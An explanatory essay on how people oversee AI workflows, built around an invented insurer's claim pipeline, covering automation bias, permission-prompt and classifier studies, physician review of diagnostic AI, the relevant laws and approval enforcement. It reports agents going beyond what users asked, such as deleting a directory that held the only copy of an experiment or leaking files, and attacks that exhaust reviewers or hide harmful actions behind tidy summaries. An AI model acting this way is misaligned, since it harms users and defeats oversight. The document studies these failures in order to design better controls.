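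Under the review rule, auditing an unflagged case loses money, because a $50 review prevents only $33 of losses on average. The audit is still worth doing because the insurer can learn about other cases from it. For example, finding one garbled page could lead the insurer to search for every sideways scan from the same clinic. The insurer should therefore reserve separate time for audits, or urgent files will take up that time. Auditors also need the page images and more time than ordinary reviewers.

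## Do people catch errors when they hold the final decision?

The insurer's physician can refuse any recommendation, but that power protects the patient only if the physician can tell which recommendations are wrong. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). They argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

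In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one project would do serious damage. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the best project. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the boss can expect a profit of:

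E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is the profit from the boss's preferred project, and α is the fraction of that profit the boss can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. The second term covers cases where the boss has formal authority but the subordinate actually makes the decision.

Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible choice for someone who knows too little to object. Overload and urgency make it more common because they leave less time to investigate. Suppose the insurer's physician has eight hours to review 40 cases of 240 pages each, which allows 12 minutes per case, or three seconds per page. If the physician reads the records behind only four cases, the workflow has real authority over the other 36, even though the physician signs all 40.

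Signing on trust is also riskier for the physician than for the boss in the model. A random project could hurt the boss's subordinate too, so a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it. A language model bears no loss from a bad answer and may state an error confidently.

### How often do people stop a dangerous command?

Claude Code, a programming agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, began replacing these prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the prompts with the classifier.

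Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that people had approved, and people stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those counts:

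| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the person's veto to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

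The experiment may exaggerate how badly people do when their own work is at stake. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had no code of their own to lose. The experiment also covered only one kind of error, an obviously dangerous command, so it provides little evidence about whether a physician would notice a missing exception in a denial.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. False alarms probably don't explain the result, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

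In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual permission prompts. Most of those commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't alarming by itself. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan may be easier to judge than a command that comes after dozens of others. Users may also reject plans because they want something different, not because they found a mistake, and Anthropic's figures can't separate these explanations.

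Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison wasn't randomised, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

People can approve harmful commands even when they are paying attention, because a permission prompt shows the command but not its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyses 290 public reports of programming agents deleting, damaging or leaking files. For example, an agent may ask to run an ordinary build command on a project that contains a malicious component. The component then reads the user's private login key, and nothing in the prompt showed that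 it would. The insurer's physician has the same problem when a tidy draft says "no physiotherapy documented" but the pages that record it are somewhere else.

### What happens when physicians review an AI system's diagnoses?

Reviewing a patient's case is closer to the insurer's task than approving commands is. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google system with several agents. One interviews the patient by text, another removes any medical advice from its messages, and a third writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician sees the write-up next to the full interview transcript and can edit the write-up before either approving the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis before the physician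 decides.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE preparing the case, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restrictions. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had prepared them, and a third group of physicians rated the results.

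| Who prepared the case | Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | Raters approved of the overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 93.3% | 6.7% | 68.3% |
| Early-career physician | 80.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 93.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% |

The cases that g-AMIE prepared had the best results after review, but the reviewers' edits improved its diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. When they disagreed with a decision, it was most often because they thought the notes needed different edits.

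This doesn't prove that the reviewers did harm. The raters found no statistically significant improvement across the quality-of-care measures after edits. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that standards developed for human-written notes don't suit AI-written ones. In interviews, reviewers said they had too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. They might have decided differently if they could have asked the patient a question.

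Reviewers did better with invented facts. g-AMIE's notes contained these errors at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the rate in clinicians' notes. A qualitative analysis found that reviewers consistently corrected these errors. They could compare each statement with the transcript on the same screen. Checking a diagnosis is harder because the reviewer has to reason through the case again.

A later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), involved real patients and a different kind of oversight. A version of AMIE interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A supervising physician watched every chat live and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. On three occasions a supervisor made a remark to the patient, once because AMIE had described a past operation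 as upcoming.

*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in October. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) gives a higher count of chats that supervisors corrected or added to, as many as six.

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The result also can't show how many dangerous errors a supervisor would catch, because there may have been none. The clinicians who later saw the patients had access to the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), they reported having had no chance to read either. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes a nationwide randomised study as under way.

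### Why do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. People were especially likely to monitor a machine poorly when other tasks competed for their attention.

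*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent evidence from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

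This simulated system made far more errors than real ones do, and no patient depended on its answers, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But it isn't negligible. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

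A missing warning can mislead people too. In a small study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI, but only 39% when they used an AI system that had failed to flag those cancers. A pass mark on the insurer's draft could therefore make the physician less likely to notice the weak leg.

Sánchez also reports an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The problem seems to be advice that people can't easily check. AI assistance works better when they can, as when a radiologist looks at a marked spot on a mammogram. In a Swedish trial with over 105,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

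### Should people leave the loop?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person be able to override the machine, and some call for "meaningful" human oversight. Green finds that most evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. The paper also finds that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift blame from the agencies that choose the algorithms to the front-line staff who use them.

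Letting people override an algorithm often doesn't improve decisions. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overruled algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. There are exceptions, such as one child-welfare programme where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

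Suppose a share a of the results is right before review. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × c > a × h

If a reviewer corrects half of the errors and 97% of the drafts are correct, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer introduces errors into fewer than about 1.5% of the correct drafts. If 99.5% are correct, the limit drops to 0.25%. A reviewer who corrects and introduces errors at the same rates can therefore improve the output of a mediocre system but worsen that of a very good one. The g-AMIE results fit this pattern, since edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses three times as often as they improved g-AMIE's.

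Two results that Sánchez describes are a serious argument for removing people from some decisions. In one trial, GPT-4 working alone scored a median of 92% on difficult written cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76%, about the same as physicians without it. The trial had only six cases and 50 physicians, and it didn't test whether a better way for physicians to work with GPT-4 would have helped. In the other result, an automated test for diabetic eye disease met its accuracy targets in 900 patients without a specialist rereading the images. If an answer is clearly right or wrong and human overrides measurably make it worse, insisting that people be able to override it harms patients.

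At the insurer, that argument could apply to counting the months of physiotherapy or checking the edition of a guideline. Even there, an organisation needs people to audit samples and correct the rules. Anthropic's results also support running an automatic screen before human review, since people miss most of what it catches.

Better error detection doesn't settle decisions on which informed people disagree, so somebody still has to hold the right to make them. If the patient stopped physiotherapy after four months because it was too painful, two physicians could agree on everything in the record and still disagree about granting an exception, because they weigh the risks of an unnecessary operation and of permanent weakness differently.

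Anthropic's earlier classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not necessarily mean agreeing to let it overwrite the shared history. Even with the newer version, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

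Someone would still have to answer to the patient. Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone, and proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm. An insurer could apply the first step to its own physicians' oversight.

### Which changes make review more effective?

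Telling reviewers to be careful does little by itself. In a trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Green also cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

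Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires. They propose changes to the software and the working day. They base their argument on earlier research and did not test these changes on agents, and the evidence varies from one change to another.

**Reviewing plans and finished units of work.** Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that similarly holds changes back until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it reduced interruptions without lowering the success rate.

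The insurer could put the orchestrator's plan at the top of the case file. If the plan includes the question "Has the patient completed six months of physiotherapy?", a physician may notice that nobody asked about the leg. But the plan can't replace the result. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

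**Showing the source evidence.** The g-AMIE reviewers had the transcript in front of them when they corrected invented facts. Vedadi and colleagues didn't test a version without it, so we don't know how much the transcript helped. At the insurer, the page number attached to each claim could link to that page, and "no physiotherapy documented" could link to the 14 pages that nobody managed to read.

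The drafter's argument may deserve less prominence. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't sway it toward approval. In Anthropic's tests, a version given the agent's messages and tool outputs did worse. That result concerns a model, but the studies on explanations suggest a similar risk for people.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers write down their view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. This doesn't fully protect them. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. But a written first judgement lets the insurer see such a switch and ask the reviewer to explain it. Writing it takes extra time, so the insurer might require it only for denials that could cause lasting harm.

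According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds complex tasks and tight deadlines to these conditions, and notes that nobody can reliably remove automation bias. These findings support giving reviewers breaks, rotating them and setting aside quiet time for difficult files, though they don't show how much each would help.

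Reviewers need enough time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation did in an earlier study, and the reviewers found it demanding. An insurer that budgets a minute per signature doesn't allow enough time for this kind of review. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against productivity targets that reward quick approval, and against giving the review to someone who benefits from a particular outcome. The insurer would have difficulty meeting the second condition because its physicians work for the company that pays for the operation.

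Hurried approvals can also affect future drafts. If the insurer trains its drafter on which recommendations physicians sign, the drafter may learn to write recommendations that are easy to sign. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback loop but do not claim to have measured it.

**Keeping skills in use.** Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after AI became routine, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%. Changes in the patient mix or the season could explain some of the drop, and the study doesn't show whether the drop lasted.

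Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect reviewers to adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Like Reid and colleagues, they recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the insurer, each physician could decide a few cases a week from the original records, with no draft or pass mark. Those cases would take longer, but the physician would keep practising finding physiotherapy notes in 240 pages of records.

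## How is human decision authority written into law and into the workflow?

The builder of the invented insurance workflow chose to put a physician at the second gate, but California law would require an insurer to leave judgements of medical necessity to licensed clinicians. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*.

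Some other rules require only that a person be able to step in, or be available if the patient objects. A physician who clicks "approve" on an unread file could therefore satisfy one of these rules while breaking a stricter one.

### What does California require of the physician?

SB 1120 requires the deciding clinician to be competent in the clinical issues involved and to review and consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The clinician must make the decision, so OPEN MINDS understates the requirement when it describes it as supervising the software, because a supervisor can watch a process and step in only occasionally.

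The law sets no minimum review time or number of pages. A court might accept a physician who read only the relevant parts of a 240-page record, but a model's one-page summary seems less likely to count as the patient's history. The insurer must also ensure that the software relies on that history, so a record reader that skips 14 pages could cause a breach before the physician opens the file.

The law is unclear about whether software can approve treatment without a clinician. Its ban on software decisions covers denials, delays and modifications, and it mentions approvals by the insurer's staff without requiring a clinician. But it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include approvals. Either way, the insurer has good reason to involve a physician, because an unnecessary fusion can't be undone.

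If the orchestrator makes a seemingly harmless request for pages it doesn't need and the decision slips by a week, the software has arguably violated the ban on delaying care. The insurer has five business days to decide once it has the information it reasonably needs. It has at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat, such as losing a major bodily function, or if waiting could jeopardise recovery. A weakening leg may well qualify for the 72-hour limit.

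If an insurer can't meet the deadline because it lacks information, needs an expert or has requested another examination, it must tell the surgeon and the patient in writing what is missing and when to expect a decision. A denial must include the clinical reasons, the criteria used and how to file a grievance. The surgeon's copy must also include the name of the responsible professional and a direct phone number.

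### When does a recommendation count as the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision can be made before any human is involved, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

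Health data gets extra protection. A contract isn't enough to justify a fully automated decision based on medical records. The insurer would also need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

Having a person sign whatever the software recommends is a risky way around these requirements after *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the CJEU, the EU's highest court. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

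The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could avoid the rules by calling its score a preparatory step. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

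The insurer's physician could easily end up in the bank's position, with formal authority over a denial but no knowledge of how the record reader produced its summary. If physicians follow the drafter almost automatically, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate alone wouldn't settle whether they do. The SCHUFA case would fit better if the insurer bought its recommendations from a vendor, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while the insurer runs its workflow itself.

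The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so patients don't have to invoke it. The article's wording may still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026.

### What does the EU AI Act add?

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. It has the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight rule, which requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

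- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system, which must then halt in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

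The requirement about automation bias looks weak, given the experiments in which training and instructions failed to prevent that bias. The power to stop the system is more useful, but the insurer has to work out what a safe state is. The railway signals around Gothenburg could turn red and hold the trains, whereas stopping an insurance file leaves a patient waiting while their leg weakens.

None of this binds companies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). Systems in use before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply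 by 2 August 2030. An insurer that launches its workflow in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years.

The invented workflow may not count as high-risk. Annex III includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance, and eligibility for public healthcare benefits. A private insurer's decision about one operation doesn't clearly fit either category.

### Who checks the models at an American bank?

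Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold in reserve. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011. The new guidance is about checking these models rather than approving their individual outputs.

Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. The insurer's physician has medical expertise but may lack independence and standing. The physician can stop one letter by refusing to sign it, while a validator with enough standing could have the faulty record reader taken out of service.

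The guidance also recommends assessing the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. That would draw attention to the insurer's drafter and verifier, which both rely on the same summary. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank can't wait, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

The guidance protects less against bad AI workflows than it appears to, because it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI and isn't enforceable. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

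### Which rules does a click on "approve" satisfy?

| Rule | What it requires of people | Status in December 2026 | Is a click enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | A clinician decides after reviewing the patient's history | In force | No, if the clinician hasn't reviewed the history |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision must not be solely automated, unless an exception applies | In force | Doubtful, if people almost always follow the software |
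| GDPR, contract and consent exceptions | A person is available to intervene when the patient contests the decision | In force | No, because the patient needs someone who can reconsider |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No click is required, but people need working controls |
| US bank guidance | Independent experts can challenge the model and get it changed | Current, but not enforceable and not for generative or agentic AI | No, because it concerns the model and not single outputs |

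A click comes closest to satisfying a rule that a person must be able to intervene, because it shows that someone had the chance, provided that "refuse" and "stop" were real options. It is poor evidence that the person actually decided. On appeal, the earlier click is irrelevant because the patient needs someone willing and able to change the result.

If the insurer designs its workflow to meet California's standard for denials, it will also meet many of the other rules' requirements for the human reviewer. It will still need a separate appeal process, a way to stop the system, and someone with the power to get a faulty model fixed.

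### Who should hold each power at the insurer?

Companies that build agent software already let people do more than accept or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has two tiers of human validation. With "user confirmation", a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. With "return of control", the person can also change the details or add context before the action goes ahead. User confirmation would suit a request for missing pages, but a denial needs return of control so that the physician can replace "no physiotherapy documented" with the correct dates. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, refused some high-risk tasks outright.

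Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and anything beyond limits that users have set. The invented insurer could apply this advice through the following decision rights, which split Fama and Jensen's steps a little further. The control program is ordinary software that enforces the order of the steps, and case handlers are office staff.

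| Action | Propose | Approve | Carry out | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a search or a failed step | Any worker | Orchestrator | The worker | Control program | Control program restores the saved version |
| Ask the surgeon for missing pages | Orchestrator | Control program if this can't delay the decision, otherwise a physician | Letter program | Any case handler | A case handler withdraws the request |
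| Pay for the operation | Drafter | Physician | Letter and payment programs | Verifier, case handler or physician, until the letter leaves | Medical director, but only before the operation |
| Deny the operation | Drafter | Physician who has reviewed the records | Letter program | Verifier, case handler or physician, until the letter leaves | The same physician at any time, or another on appeal |
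| Announce a late decision | Control program | Physician | Letter program | Physician, by deciding in time | Nobody, because the time has passed |
| Change a model or a policy rule | Engineers or medical staff | Medical director, after independent tests | Engineers | Audit team | Engineers restore the previous version |

No model can approve a decision on the operation. Many more parties, including the verifier, can stop a decision than can approve one, because a mistaken stop usually delays the operation by hours, while a wrong denial can delay it by months. But every stop has to alert a physician immediately, because a stop that nobody notices becomes a delay caused by software.

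The physician who signed a denial can also reverse it, which allows a quick correction when the surgeon phones. An appeal should go to someone else, since people may be reluctant to overturn their own decisions.

These rights work only inside the insurer. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open environments that nobody controls. An internal claims-processing workflow is their example of the first kind. If the surgeon's office also uses an agent, the insurer can withdraw its denial but can't make that agent restore a cancelled operating slot. The two organisations would have to agree in advance how to handle reversals.

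### How does software enforce an approval?

A table of rights has no effect if the orchestrator can send the letter itself. The letter program should therefore run these checks before sending a denial:

1. The approval carries the credential of an authorised physician.
2. The letter and the case file are exactly the versions that the physician approved.
3. The physician has resolved every open warning, such as the one about 14 unreadable pages.
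4. Nobody has pressed stop.

If a check fails or doesn't finish, the letter stays where it is.

Separate credentials make the first check meaningful. A credential is a digital key that proves who is making a request. The orchestrator's key opens the case file, the physician's key approves decisions, and only the letter program's key can send mail. No model should have access to the physician's key, even temporarily. This is least privilege, the security practice of giving each component only the access its current task requires. Keys should also expire so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

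For the second check, the software can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different code. When the physician approves the denial, the system calculates a hash of the letter, the records and the policy edition, and stores it with the approval. Just before sending, the letter program calculates the hash again and compares the two. If the orchestrator has reworded the letter or the surgeon's missing pages have arrived since the approval, the hashes don't match and the file goes back to the physician.

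The hash proves that the physician approved this exact file, but not that the physician read it or that it is correct.

A timeout must never count as an approval, and it shouldn't become a silent denial, which happens when a file sits in a queue and nobody tells the patient. The control program should warn the physician well before the legal deadline, then warn a manager, and finally prepare the written notice of delay for a physician to sign.

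The workflow also needs a log of what the physician saw. It should record which version was on the screen, which pages the physician opened and for how long, which warnings appeared, and how often the verifier had failed the file. Each entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain and makes the tampering visible. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so the audit team should keep a copy.

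Such a log can show that a physician approved a denial after eight seconds without opening the records, but not whether a physician who opened all 240 pages understood them. Managers could also misuse it to reward fast approvals, so the insurer should restrict who can see it and for what purpose.

Workflows need specific mechanisms for stopping agents and undoing their actions. IMDA recommends running emergency stops on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework adds milder measures, such as slowing an agent's tool calls or cutting off its access to sensitive resources before shutting it down. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them as a unit.

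A denial letter can't be taken back once it is sent, so the insurer could hold each one for a few hours before releasing it. California allows the insurer 24 hours to tell the surgeon its decision and two business days to write to the patient, which leaves time for a short hold. An urgent approval should go out immediately.

### How many cases can a reviewer handle?

The software can enforce every approval and still fail if the physicians have too many files. Suppose 200 files a week need a physician and each takes 30 minutes to review properly. Three physicians with 25 hours each per week can review 150, so the backlog grows by 50 files a week. After three weeks it reaches 150 files, a full week's work. A new file then waits five working days before anyone opens it, which uses up California's normal deadline.

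Managers could appear to solve this problem by cutting each review to 22.5 minutes, and only the workflow's log would show the change.

To stay under the workload cap that Reid and colleagues recommend, the insurer could slow its models, but surgeons would keep sending requests. The insurer would do better to set a minimum review time for serious denials and have the control program raise an alarm when the queue reaches, say, two days' work. In the example, the alarm would come early in the second week, which leaves time to bring in a fourth physician. The fourth physician would stop the backlog from growing, but clearing it would take extra hours.

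The insurer can also send physicians fewer trivial questions. Microsoft told American standards officials in March 2026 that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Google DeepMind researchers have warned that attackers could wear reviewers down with approval requests, or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. Limiting the queue would help with the first attack, but reviewers need the original material to guard against the second.

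Reviewers should be able to report that they have run out of time. At the insurer, physicians should have an "I can't review this properly today" button next to "approve" and "refuse", because many will sign if the only alternative is missing a target. Pressing the button would send the file to another physician and record a shortage of capacity.

### Does naming an approver create a scapegoat?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

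One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. The pass mark on the insurer's draft is a similar indicator. It shows that the draft matches the summary, but the physician may take it to mean that the draft matches the records.

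The objection applies to a law that puts one physician's name on every denial. That physician probably didn't choose the record reader, write the verifier's instructions or set the number of cases per day. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the physician who signed. Green made much the same criticism of government oversight policies.

Removing the name would make things worse for the patient, though. With a direct phone number, the surgeon can call the physician who signed the denial and explain that the leg is getting weaker and that the physiotherapy notes are on pages 201 to 214. The physician can reverse the denial the same day. Without the number, the surgeon has to start with a general complaints line.

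A better answer to Elish is to make responsibility depend on authority, information and time. The physician needs the power to refuse a file without penalty, access to the original records and enough time to read them. If any of these is missing, the physician shouldn't be held responsible for the resulting error. The log can then be used as evidence for the physician as well as against. If it shows that the screen displayed no warning about the 14 pages, whoever built or approved that screen is responsible instead.

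California's law partly supports this division. The named professional is responsible for the individual denial, but the insurer's medical director must ensure that the review process complies with the law, and the regulator can fine the insurer. The insurer must also ensure that the software doesn't "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient, which is a very strict duty if taken literally.

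Some errors will still get past a physician who has enough time and can see every page, such as when a clinic sends the records of another patient with the same name. No approval screen can prevent all of these errors. The company chose to rely on the workflow and can test it across thousands of cases, so it should pay for them even when the physician did nothing wrong.

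## How is a multi-model workflow evaluated?

An insurer that is responsible for its workflow's errors needs to know how many there are and where they come from. The number of correct final decisions, the obvious measure, doesn't show whether the workflow made few errors or caught many, who caught them, or how much the checking cost.

A final score also leaves out harm done along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents did programming, computer and science tasks. It found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long experiment, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Checking only the last step would also miss many failures, because that step was correct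 when judged by itself in 84.1% of the failed programming and computer runs.

A right answer can also rest on wrong reasons, as *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) points out for models that look for security flaws in software. The insurer might correctly deny an operation but cite a rule that doesn't apply. The patient would get a false explanation, and the same mistake could cause a wrong denial in another case.

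### Which numbers describe the whole workflow?

In this invented example, two versions of the insurer's workflow each handle 1,000 requests. Physicians sign every decision but reread the full records only for escalated files. Both versions escalate every file that fails verification, plus 60 files that pass but where an error would be especially harmful. A full review costs $50, and a released error costs $10,000. The drafter gets 100 recommendations wrong in version A and 50 in version B.

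| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Errors released without a flag | 25 | 38 |
| False acceptance: wrong drafts that the verifier passes | 30 of 100 (30%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| False rejection: right drafts that the verifier fails | 45 of 900 (5%) | 9 of 950 (0.9%) |
| Errors escalated | 75 of 100 (75%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Escalations that were needed | 75 of 175 (43%) | 12 of 78 (15%) |
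| Reviewer catch rate: escalated errors that physicians correct | 60 of 75 (80%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Average wait for an escalated file | 1.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Cost of reviews and released errors | $408,750 | $403,900 |

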